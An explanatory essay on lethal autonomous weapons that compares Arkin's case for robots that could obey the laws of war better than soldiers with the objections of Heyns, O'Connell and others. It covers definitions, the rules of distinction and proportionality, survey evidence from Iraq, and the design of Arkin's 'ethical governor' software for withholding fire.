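# Meaningful human control over lethal autonomous weapons, and the debate between Arkin, Heyns and O'Connell

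## Autonomous weapons and the rules on whom they may attack

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets on their own once a person has switched them on. Navies have used simple ones against incoming missiles for decades with little protest. But since the late 2000s, roboticists, lawyers, soldiers and diplomats have argued over whether any army should have machines that would select people as targets.

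Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asks whether machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of fear, rage, revenge or fatigue. Machines feel none of these, and Arkin expects that a well-designed one could someday spare lives. Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, was the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings when he put the opposing case to the Human Rights Council in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). Mary Ellen O'Connell, who teaches international law at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, writes on the law governing the use of force. Heyns and O'Connell both argue that a human must always make the decision to kill, however well the machine aims. No firing trial could settle the disagreement, because they would object even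 to a machine that performed exactly as Arkin hopes.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons use nearly the same definition. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a US Department of Defense directive, described an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by its operator, where "engage" means attack. Heyns used the same wording a year later for what he called lethal autonomous robotics, and noted that Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban, had also endorsed it.

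Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on what "select" means. The Department classes many weapons as semi-autonomous because they find their own way to a target that a person has chosen. They may track and rank targets, time the shot and home in, as long as an operator has picked the individual target or the specific group. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot decides to launch it at an aircraft that shows up on long-range radar, and the missile then steers itself. Horowitz points out that if this kind of homing counted as selecting, autonomous weapons would have existed since the Second World War.

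The Department of Defense's reissue of *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) clarified the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group that an operator can select, but a model of tank does not. So a missile that an operator sends against a particular formation of six tanks is semi-autonomous, but the same missile is autonomous if sent to look for any tank of that model.

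Governments have taken longer to agree on a definition. As late as July 2026, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what an autonomous weapon is. A group of government experts then settled on a working description in a report adopted on 4 September, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss these systems. According to the UN transcript of the session, the chair drew much the same line as the Americans, saying that a system still fits the description if people set only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack. The chair also said that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for.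 Taken literally, that would cover a gun with an automatic mode even when its crew leaves the mode off.

The description is provisional, and Turkey stated for the record that the description leaves future understandings open. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Horowitz and Kahn think lawmakers should in any case ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous.

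Heyns also distinguishes "autonomous" from "automatic" systems. An automatic system, such as a household appliance, works in structured and predictable surroundings. An autonomous system can work in open, changing surroundings, so nobody can fully predict what it will do, especially in battle or when it encounters other autonomous systems. Calling a robot "autonomous" does not imply that it has anything like free will. It senses, processes what it has sensed and acts, all without moral agency.

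This distinction does not fully match the definition. A gun that fires at anything fast and low coming towards a ship across empty sea is close to an appliance in Heyns's sense, but it is an autonomous weapon under the American wording because it selects and engages targets. Landmines also kill without anyone deciding to at that moment, but the Department of Defense left them out of its directive.

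Another set of terms describes the human's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, no one approves or supervises its attacks. People are still part of what Heyns calls the "wider loop", because they set the weapon's goals and decide when to switch it on and, if necessary, off.

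Sources differ on how to classify the middle case, on-the-loop weapons. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), classifies them as semi-autonomous, whereas the Department of Defense counts them as autonomous because they need no human input after activation. The American usage is better for this debate because, as Heyns points out, a robot may decide in nanoseconds, using information its supervisor cannot access, which leaves the supervisor on the loop only in name. The presence of humans around a weapon is therefore weak evidence that they control it. Many states and campaigners want a standard for what those humans must know and be able to do. They call it meaningful human control, a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into use in 2013. The Department of Defense prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment".

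### Four weapons, from remote control to the sentry gun

A remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper has a human in the loop because its crew, who may be on another continent, choose the target and fire. Horowitz imagines a Reaper with software to search for particular people and fire missiles at them by itself. It would look identical from the outside, so an inspector could not tell the two aircraft apart by looking at them. No military appeared to be planning such an aircraft when he wrote.

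Phalanx is a fast-firing gun that defends warships at close range against missiles and aircraft. Horowitz writes that the operator of such a gun normally identifies each threat and fires at it. When more threats arrive than a person can handle, the operator turns on an automatic mode, and the computer picks the targets and fires until it has dealt with them or someone uses the override switch. The human is in the loop in the normal mode and on the loop in the automatic mode.

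Harpy, an Israeli flying munition, loiters over an area, detects radar of a certain type and destroys it without a person approving the particular target. Horowitz thinks it is arguably already a fully autonomous weapon, and that it is fairly easy to predict because it runs no complicated algorithm. But it will destroy the radar whether the radar is on a military base or on the roof of a school.

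Those weapons target machines, but the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed with Korea University for the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, targets people. It is designed to treat anyone in the zone as an enemy. It requests an access code by voice, and if it receives no correct answer it can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or shoot to kill. How much of this it does without a human operator is disputed. Heyns reported that humans operated the guns but that the guns had an "automatic mode", while Samsung Techwin had said in 2010 that they could not fire automatically at what they detected. Because no civilian should be in the zone, the gun hardly needs to distinguish civilians from combatants. In a village, the same rule would get civilians killed.

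Heyns wrote in 2013 that no one had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy. That may have changed. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry said that drones with no human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, but nobody has proved the claim.

### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The core rules also bind states that never joined the treaty, such as the United States, because they are customary law. The drafters had in mind human fighters who look at a scene and decide. The dispute is partly about whether the law therefore requires a human to decide.

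Distinction is the rule that a party to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. A tank crew may fire on an enemy ammunition truck but not on the baker's van behind it. The rule also forbids indiscriminate attacks. Heyns concludes that using an autonomous weapon is unlawful in any situation where it cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians, so a weapon that passes this test over open sea may fail it in a town.

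Whether a person is a lawful target can change within seconds. Someone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through wounds, capture or surrender, may not be attacked. A rifleman who drops his weapon and raises his hands gains this protection at once, though the enemy could lawfully have shot him a moment before. He keeps it as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

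A civilian who participates directly in hostilities loses protection from attack for as long as the participation lasts. A farmer who buries a bomb under a supply road is a lawful target while he digs, but he is a protected civilian again the next week when he is back in his field. Lawyers disagree about when participation begins and ends, including whether the walk home counts. No uniform marks the change, so an attacker has to infer it from what the person is doing and why.

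Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. A commander who expects a bomb to kill thirty civilians in a block of flats may not drop it to stop one sniper on the roof. An attack is judged by what the attacker expected beforehand, even if the actual death toll differs. The treaty does not specify how much military advantage justifies a given number of civilian deaths, and Heyns points out that a target's value changes as the conflict develops, so an attack that was proportionate one day may be disproportionate the next.

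The duty to take precautions in attack requires those who plan or carry out an attack to take all feasible steps to spare civilians. These include checking the target, choosing the means and timing with care, and cancelling if circumstances change. A pilot with orders to bomb a bridge must hold off if a school bus drives onto it. This duty is hard to meet with a weapon that searches for targets for hours after launch. The officer who checked the area may have stopped watching long before the weapon attacks, leaving only the weapon's own systems to detect civilians who have since arrived.

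Arkin can compare machines with soldiers on all of these rules, at least in principle, by asking which breaks them less often. It is harder to compare them on the Martens Clause, which Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899 and which Protocol I repeats. Where no specific rule applies, the clause keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. A commander who uses a new kind of weapon against enemy troops therefore cannot justify its effects merely by showing that no treaty mentions it.

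It is unclear how much the clause forbids by itself. Heyns reads it as a binding rule that prohibits weapons contrary to public conscience. Others read it as a reminder that customary law still applies where no treaty does, which would mean it bans nothing by itself. No treaty is dedicated to autonomous weapons, so the choice between these readings matters more than it would for poison gas, which specific treaties cover. The clause also covers combatants, whom the rules on civilian harm do little to protect. Heyns's objection extends to them, because he doubts that it is permissible for a machine to decide to kill anyone.

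Outside armed conflict, human rights law sets stricter limits on killing. A soldier may shoot an enemy combatant, even one who is asleep, but a police officer may kill only as a last resort, to protect life against an imminent threat. Heyns thought that autonomous weapons were bound to have difficulty meeting that standard, and he feared that states would use them anyway, against demonstrators, in "wars" on drugs, or against suspected terrorists in countries where no armed conflict exists. An army that posts a sentry gun between two hostile armies can at least argue that whoever crosses the line is an enemy soldier. A government that posted the same gun on an ordinary border in peacetime could not make that argument, and a trespasser's failure to give the password would not justify firing.

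## Arkin's argument that robots could spare more civilians than soldiers do

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argues roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war, and they do so for reasons that return in every war, such as fear, revenge, poor training and weak leadership.
2. Engineers could build machines that lack many of these causes of error.
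3. A machine has to do better than human soldiers would in comparable circumstances. It does not have to be perfect.
4. So machines might one day kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, and research that could bring this about is worth pursuing.

The conclusion is about research, and Arkin does not claim to have built such a machine. He later wrote in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) that if robots did turn out to obey the law better than soldiers, there might even be a moral duty to use them. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's view that armies fighting in cities have a moral duty to use precision-guided munitions.

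### Six reasons to expect better from a machine

Arkin gives six reasons why a robot might spare more civilians than a soldier would, and the most important is probably that it doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car fail to slow down has a second or two to decide whether it carries a bomb, and waiting may kill him. A robot can wait, or drive up to the car and look, because if there is a bomb, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier.

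Robots may also eventually have better sensors than people, including radar that sees through walls and instruments that pick up ground vibrations. Their designers can leave out fear and anger. Before firing, robots can combine reports from many distant sensors faster than any person could. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record and report what they do, which might deter some of them from committing abuses.

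The remaining reason is that robots need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to an analysis cited in Kevin Jon Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the captain had tentatively taken the approaching aircraft to be hostile, and he set aside the possibility that it was civilian although it occurred to crew members more than once. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but its operators ignored this and believed the aircraft was descending.

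The case supports Arkin's argument because the crew got the aircraft's altitude wrong even though their equipment had it right. But it does not show that an autonomous Vincennes would have held its fire. A climbing aircraft is not necessarily an airliner, and a machine would have applied whatever threat rules its designers had written for a warship expected to come under attack.

Several of the six advantages do not require an autonomous weapon. An unarmed robot could watch the soldiers, and better sensors would also help a human gunner. Remote control already removes the need for self-preservation, since the crew of a Reaper drone can wait without putting themselves at risk. Only speed and the absence of emotion and bias support autonomy itself.

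Crews who are out of danger can still misjudge a target. In 2021 an American drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Heller reports that the Air Force general who investigated the strike blamed confirmation bias, which is much the same as scenario fulfilment. The military expected a suicide attack from a car of that make and model in that place, and the operators discounted signs that they were watching a different car.

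### What the survey from Iraq shows

Arkin's main evidence that soldiers often break the rules is a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office. Between late August and early October of that year, a team in Iraq collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the survey was part of a series that began in 2003 and was the first of them to ask about battlefield ethics. The table gives some of the results. The last row comes from the philosopher Nathan Wood's *The Problem with Killer Robots*, which draws on the same report, and the other rows come from Arkin's list.

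| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |
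| Admitted harming noncombatants when it was not necessary | 4% | 7% |

Arkin also reports that about 10% admitted mistreating noncombatants, but that figure includes needless damage to property as well as hitting and kicking people. According to Wood, angry troops were seven times more likely to use unnecessary violence against noncombatants. This is what we would expect if Arkin is right, although heavy fighting may both make troops angry and give them more chances to commit such violence.

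HuffPost reported that officials chose the units that had seen the most combat, so the survey does not represent the whole American force. These may be the right troops to ask, since Arkin wants to know how people behave in that kind of fighting.

Troops may also hide what they have done, though anonymity helps. *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, a comparison of questionnaires among military personnel, found that more people reported signs of post-traumatic stress when nobody could identify them. But *Combat exposure and behavioral health in U.S. Army Special Forces* warns that some people may still be uncomfortable reporting that they were responsible for a noncombatant's death. The real rate of abuse in the surveyed units was therefore probably higher than the admitted one. The questions about attitudes are harder to use, because a Marine who doubts that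 he would report a friend has not necessarily harmed anyone.

None of the findings Arkin lists measures unlawful killings, which matter most to his argument. *Mechanisms of Moral Injury Following Military Sexual Trauma and Combat* states that about 15% of US Army veterans of Iraq and 30% of Marine veterans reported killings of noncombatants, but these figures do not separate accidents from crimes. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. If that is roughly right, a robot that never gets angry will save few people unless it is also better than soldiers at recognising civilians.

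Arkin's older figures add little. He cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which every man who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. Because the study counts witnesses together with killers, a single massacre seen by a whole company could add every man in it to the total. Arkin also repeats S. L. A. Marshall's 1947 claim that only 15% of 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Heller cites 90% for soldiers in Vietnam. Arkin's argument does not depend on either firing rate, and a low rate would if anything count in favour of human soldiers, because soldiers who do not fire do not shoot civilians.

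### Arkin's own limits, and why he prefers a moratorium

Arkin expects machines to outperform soldiers eventually, but "not soon and not easily". He lists several unsolved problems, including turning treaties into rules a machine can apply, telling combatants from civilians, recognising people who are hors de combat, and making clear who is responsible for what a robot does. His laboratory's software for withholding fire, which the US Army Research Office helped fund, had run only in simulation.

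Arkin also limits where the robots should work. They would serve alongside soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations. He has wars between states in mind and considers counterinsurgency out of reach for now. This is awkward for his argument, because the soldiers in the survey were fighting insurgents who wore no uniforms, and he names the lack of a clearly defined enemy as one cause of war crimes. Robots that work only where the enemy is easy to identify would be absent from many of the places where soldiers behave worst.

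Arkin partly agrees with his opponents on policy. He supports the moratorium that Heyns proposed, under which states would hold back these weapons until they meet international standards. He thinks a permanent ban would probably be unenforceable, and premature because research might still show that the weapons protect civilians. But he says he would not oppose a ban if international society decided on one.

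### Does the argument compare an ideal robot with a bad soldier?

Critics of autonomous weapons often say that Arkin compares soldiers at their worst with machines at their best. Heller, who teaches international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks the critics make the opposite mistake. He says they imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on his decisions, and that no such soldier exists.

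Heller discusses an example from Human Rights Watch in which two children play with toy guns near a soldier and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. Human Rights Watch expects a human to recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, whereas a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it. Heller concedes that human understanding could prevent a shooting if the guns look real. But he then considers a more realistic soldier, a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours and has recently watched a friend die. With fighting all around him and fifteen-year-old boys pointing what look like rifles, that soldier may well shoot.

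Whereas Arkin's soldiers go wrong mostly through anger, bad leadership or bad training, Heller's go wrong because of how human minds work under pressure. He draws on several decades of experiments:

- In a Norwegian study of severely sleep-deprived military cadets, 59% were willing to follow an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.
- Police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who either held a gun or were surrendering. Anxiety nearly doubled their errors, to almost 20%.
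- American cadets mistook tools for guns more often after they had seen pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.
- Naval officers who judged the threat from approaching aircraft in a realistic simulation favoured evidence for what they already believed. The experienced officers were as biased as the trainees.

The last of these experiments is close to what happened on the Vincennes, and it suggests that more practice would not have helped. Heller finds little evidence that military training can prevent such errors, and he argues that a person supervising each attack as it happens would be prone to them too. He would therefore have people choose lawful targets before the battle, when they are rested and have time, and certify that the weapon can attack those targets at least as lawfully as soldiers could.

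These experiments make Arkin's first premise much stronger, because they show that decent and well-trained people also make the errors. But they don't measure how often soldiers wrongly kill civilians in battle, and they cover only humans, not robots. Marta Bo, one of Heller's critics, doubts that anyone can compare the two without clear benchmarks for human error. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, calls this a legitimate concern but thinks that the experiments and the statistics on shooting accuracy are sufficient. In an Army simulation with 2,000 soldiers, a quarter failed to hit even 23 of 40 targets. Such poor shooting can endanger bystanders, but the statistics don't measure how often soldiers choose the wrong person to aim at.

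The evidence about machines is thinner. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object that Heller compares real soldiers with an imagined, perfectly rational machine. They traced his figure of nearly 95% accuracy in recognising weapons to a company's promotional video for a product that finds concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels, where it doesn't have to deal with camouflage or gunfire. They also point out that armies build targeting systems for speed and volume, which is a problem for Arkin too, because his robot would save civilians largely by taking its time.

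Heller accepts that companies' claims deserve distrust, but says his argument does not depend on them. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of fighting only if it can prove that the weapon obeys the law there at least as well as soldiers do. He thinks weapons may pass this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, and perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. He also expects machines to improve faster than people. An army can put a machine through far more simulated situations than a recruit, and no exercise can give a recruit a realistic fear of death. This advantage depends on the quality of the simulations, though, and Schwarz and Renic note that developers often train and test these systems on small or artificial datasets.

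Heller's test seems a sound rule for protecting civilians, but it is stricter than it looks. A state would have to know how often its own soldiers err in a particular kind of fighting, and how often the weapon would err against an enemy trying to deceive it. A state might be able to establish this for fighting over open sea. For a weapon meant to pick out people in a town, perhaps only using it there would provide enough evidence.

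Wood accepts Arkin's claims about what robots could do but draws a different conclusion. If a robot can aim better than any human, approach an armed man to see what he is doing, and accept being shot at, it has little reason to kill him. Wood argues that making such a robot lethal would therefore break the rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. This is legally debatable, since soldiers may ordinarily kill enemy combatants who have not surrendered. The argument also applies better to a robot on the ground than to a drone with missiles, which cannot use milder force. But it is a fair challenge to Arkin, whose main reason for trusting the robot is that it can risk holding its fire.

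### Orders from people who want civilians dead

Soldiers sometimes kill civilians deliberately, not because they lose control. Arkin's own list of motives includes genocide, looting, punishing a population and the belief that killing civilians will help win the war. He replies that these ways of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence and that nobody should build them into a robot. But a robot could destroy a village for a commander without sharing his reasons, as long as it accepted his list of targets. Heyns recognised this when he wrote that robots would not torture civilians unless someone programmed them to.

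Heller answers that engineers could build in the basic rules of the law so that no commander can override them. Such a robot would not attack anyone it had identified as a civilian, even if ordered to. Soldiers can refuse such orders, but he thinks they rarely do, and he cites a count of twenty conflicts, each with more than a thousand civilians deliberately killed per year.

But whoever controls the army also controls the software. The governments and militias behind those killings are the least likely to install such a rule, or to leave it in place if a supplier installed it. Arkin mentions that even ordinary armed forces may be reluctant to let a robot refuse an order. So the safeguard could work in an army that wants to obey the law and whose crimes are committed by angry or frightened troops. It would do very little against crimes ordered from the top, and the robots would replace the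 few soldiers who might have refused the order or testified about it afterwards.

### Could robots make war more common?

Arkin's argument concerns how many civilians die in a given war, but governments may start more wars if fewer of their soldiers die. Arkin lists this among the objections to his view and says he has answered it elsewhere. Heller considers it the most persuasive objection and thinks its supporters have understated it. In experiments in two Western countries, public support for military action fell as the number of foreign civilian deaths rose, and it made little difference whether the civilians shared the respondents' religion. So if robots did spare civilians as Arkin hopes, that too would make war easier to support.

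As a hypothetical example, if robots cut civilian deaths in the average war by 30% but wars became 50% more frequent, total civilian deaths would rise by 5%. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect. The experiments measure what people tell researchers about hypothetical wars, not how governments decide whether to invade. Still, Arkin's case rests on saving lives, so he has to account for any effect robots have on the number of wars.

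Heller nevertheless does not think this justifies a ban. High-altitude bombers, drones and even sniper rifles also keep soldiers out of danger, and few people would ban them for that reason. A ban would also bind states that are defending themselves. Ukraine would have to send soldiers where it could have sent machines, in the hope that some other government would be more reluctant to start a war. These are good replies to anyone who wants to single out autonomous weapons, but they do not help Arkin show that robots would save lives overall. If all these other weapons have made war easier to start, robots probably would too.

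## The ethical governor, Arkin's software for withholding fire

A robot that can wait before firing still needs a way to tell when it should not fire. Arkin's laboratory designed software to do this in a three-year project for the US Army. In his final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin calls the software an artificial "conscience". It limits what the robot may do, based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are an army's orders about when its forces may fire.

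The ethical governor, the central component of Arkin's design, sits between the part of the robot that chooses actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it blocks any lethal action that fails a series of coded checks. Arkin named it after the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits. The design has three other components. One builds the legal limits into the robot's individual behaviours, another restricts its weapons after an attack goes badly, and the third requires people to accept responsibility before the robot sets out.

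### Which actions the robot may take

Arkin first describes formally what the robot must never do. At any moment the robot's controller turns sensor readings into some action, such as turning, following a vehicle or releasing a missile. Arkin writes ρ for that action and sorts all possible actions into sets:

- P contains every action the robot can take.
- P_lethal contains the actions in P that use lethal force.
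- P_l-ethical contains the lethal actions that the laws of war and the rules of engagement allow.
- P_l-unethical contains all other lethal actions, so it equals P_lethal − P_l-ethical.
- P_permissible contains everything except the unethical lethal actions, so it equals P − P_l-unethical.

Every action ρ that the robot carries out must fall outside P_l-unethical, the set of unethical lethal actions. If the controller outputs an action from that set, the governor replaces it with a "null response", and the robot does not fire. The governor restricts only lethal force, so the robot may always fly home or take a photograph.

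These definitions state only a goal, so the governor uses a list of constraints to determine which set a particular missile launch belongs to.

### Prohibitions, obligations and the rule for firing

A constraint is a short record with a description the operator can read and a logical formula the software can evaluate. One constraint in the prototype forbids attacks near cultural landmarks. Its formula is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", which is true when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a landmark.

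Some constraints are prohibitions, which come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Others are obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged", which come only from the rules of engagement. The software keeps the laws of war in a long-term memory that stays the same from mission to mission, and changing it requires "two-key" permission. It keeps the orders for each mission in a short-term memory.

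The governor lets the robot fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, explain that the robot needs an obligation as well as permission because the mission's orders should define exactly what it must attack. This requirement makes it easier to trace a shot to an order that somebody wrote. It also prevents a robot with no obligations in its memory from firing.

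The governor needs facts about the scene before it can evaluate any formula. For each possible target, the robot's perception system supplies a pair (p, λ), where p is a class such as "combatant" and λ is the certainty of that classification. Mission planners set a threshold τ for each class in advance. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, but it can move to get a better view. The software then turns the sensor data, the map and the mission orders into simple statements, such as "Target Within Killzone", and checks the constraints against them. It repeats the process each time the controller outputs an action.

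In simplified form, the rule is:

```
Start only if lethal force is authorised, military necessity
exists and a human has accepted responsibility.

IF certainty about the target is below the threshold:
    do not fire
ELSE IF any prohibition is true:
    do not fire; report the reason and replan
ELSE IF no obligation is true:
    do not fire; continue the mission
ELSE:
    FOR each weapon, starting with the most effective:
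        find the release point with the least expected harm
            that violates no prohibition
        IF that harm is acceptable for this target:
            fire from that point and stop
    do not fire
```

If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take the person prisoner.

The prototype assesses proportionality in the loop at the end. Each target has a military necessity level from 1 to 5. At level 1 the governor allows no collateral damage, at level 2 low damage, at levels 3 and 4 medium damage, and at level 5 high damage. To estimate the harm, labelled "carnage" in the algorithm, the software adds up the expected damage to buildings and the expected casualties, including combatants and friendly troops as well as civilians. The laboratory invented the levels and limits for its demonstrations. In a real war somebody would have to decide how important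 a target was and how many civilian deaths counted as "medium", because the treaty leaves those judgements open and the software needs them as inputs.

### Fighters in a cemetery

The laboratory based one of its scenarios on an incident from September 2006, when, according to the Associated Press, the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The simulated version uses an armed drone on a fixed route, with permission to attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two "kill zones". One of the zones contains a cemetery. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12s, which are 500-pound bombs. The governor handles the encounter as follows:

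1. The drone detects a group of enemy fighters in the cemetery and identifies them with enough certainty to pass the threshold.
2. The controller outputs a command to attack. The laboratory had set it to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to stop.
3. The governor produces statements about the scene, including that the target is identified, is inside the kill zone, is a gathering of troops and is near a cultural landmark.
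4. It retrieves the active constraints and evaluates the prohibitions first. The fighters are inside the mission area, so the ban on attacks outside it does not apply. But the software counts the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the formula for landmarks is true.
5. The governor sends a signal to the "lethality permitter", the gate in front of the weapons, which suppresses the attack. The drone goes back to its mission.
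6. The robot's planning system receives the reason for the refusal, so that it or a human commander can replan.

One prohibition is enough to stop an attack, so the governor never evaluated the obligations or searched for a weapon, even though the fighters were on the list of targets that the robot was supposed to attack.

The soldiers in the real incident also held their fire, so the software reproduced a decision that people had already made. The coded rule is also broader than the law, which restricts attacks on cultural property but does not forbid every attack on fighters near it. It is also debatable whether an ordinary cemetery counts as cultural property. The rule errs on the side of restraint, as Arkin wants, but an army whose robots kept withholding fire when an attack was lawful would be tempted to loosen it.

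### A convoy next to a taxi

The cemetery scenario does not cover the weapon search, so the laboratory ran another scenario that does. The drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy, and an obligation to attack convoys does, so the governor searches for a weapon and a release point. It rejects points from which the bomb would damage the hospital, because a prohibition protects hospitals, or the apartment building, because the convoy is not important enough to justify that much harm. It permits the attack when it finds a point that spares both buildings, although the people in the taxi may die.

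The algorithm checks the most effective weapon first and stops at the first acceptable option. In the prototype's invented data, the GBU-12 bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and endangers civilians within 20 feet. Once the algorithm finds an acceptable way to drop the bomb, it never checks the missiles. If each missile's chance is independent, all four together would have about a 59% chance of destroying the convoy (1 − 0.8⁴), probably with much less danger to the taxi.

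A commander might reasonably prefer the bomb, since a missile that misses warns the convoy. But the duty to take precautions includes choosing weapons with a view to minimising civilian harm, and this algorithm minimises harm only among the ways of using one weapon. An engineer could easily make it compare all the weapons before choosing, but it would still need a rule for how much military effectiveness to give up to spare a civilian, and the law does not contain one.

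### The behaviours and the adaptor

Checking every attack at the last moment is a crude way to control a robot whose other software keeps initiating attacks. Arkin therefore also wants to design each of the robot's behaviours to produce lethal actions only within the legal limits. The governor would then be a second check that rarely had to intervene. The simulated drone's controller had no such limits, so the simulations tested only the governor.

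The ethical adaptor deals with attacks that pass every check and still go wrong. It uses a number that Arkin calls guilt, although the robot feels nothing. The number rises when an attack does more harm than the robot had estimated. As it passes successive thresholds, the robot loses the use of its more destructive weapons, and eventually of all of them. The adaptor can work only if the robot correctly identifies the people it has hit. A drone that flies on after dropping a bomb, or that wrongly classes the dead as combatants, would not restrict its weapons.

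The adaptor can also change the constraints, but Arkin and colleagues want this to happen only between missions, with every change explained to the operator before the robot goes out again. The constraints are explicit statements, so a person can read and correct them. For this reason, they did not recommend neural networks, which store what they learn as numerical weights, for any of the ethical components.

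### The responsibility advisor and the override

The responsibility advisor is a program that the operator has to go through before a mission. It works in five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, and the program checks that this person may run the mission.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
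3. The program shows the mission's obligations one at a time, with related cases from the news, and the operator has to accept each one.
4. It shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, which the operator also has to accept.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the program passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

The purpose is to make clear beforehand who is answerable for what, although a typed name does not settle whether it would be fair to blame that person for what the robot later does. Besides operators, Arkin and colleagues hold responsible the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code. They note that badly written or badly explained rules have already contributed to unlawful acts and to the deaths of soldiers.

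The advisor also manages overrides. Heller wants engineers to prevent commanders from overriding the basic rules. The Georgia Tech design allows an exception, which its designers base on the philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that leaders may break the laws of war when they face an imminent catastrophe. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and a superior, would both have to send codes, and the system would immediately report the override to military lawyers and international authorities. The designers say it may be wise to leave this option out, so that the system could err only by not firing. One person can stop an attack without giving an explanation.

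The design combines the governor's output with the operator's override like this:

| Governor's output | Operator overrides? | Can the weapon fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | No |
| Do not fire | Yes | Yes |
| Fire | No | Yes |
| Fire | Yes | No |

This is the logical function "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor has set. That could be dangerous if the situation changes while the override is active. Suppose an operator stops an attack on a truck, and a moment later the truck drives up to a hospital. The governor's output changes to "do not fire", but according to the table, the override now allows the weapon to fire. The two-person rule should prevent this, but only if the software applies it whenever the governor's output changes as well as when somebody presses the button. Two separate controls, one that only stops attacks and one that only permits them,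 would be safer.

In an online survey that Arkin's laboratory ran for the same Army project, 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, and 66% wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. But 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations. The typical respondent was a highly educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the general public may well be more hostile to such robots.

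### What the demonstrations tested

Arkin says in his final report that the project met all its goals, which were to survey opinion and to design, build and test the software. The goals did not include showing that an armed robot would spare civilians in a war.

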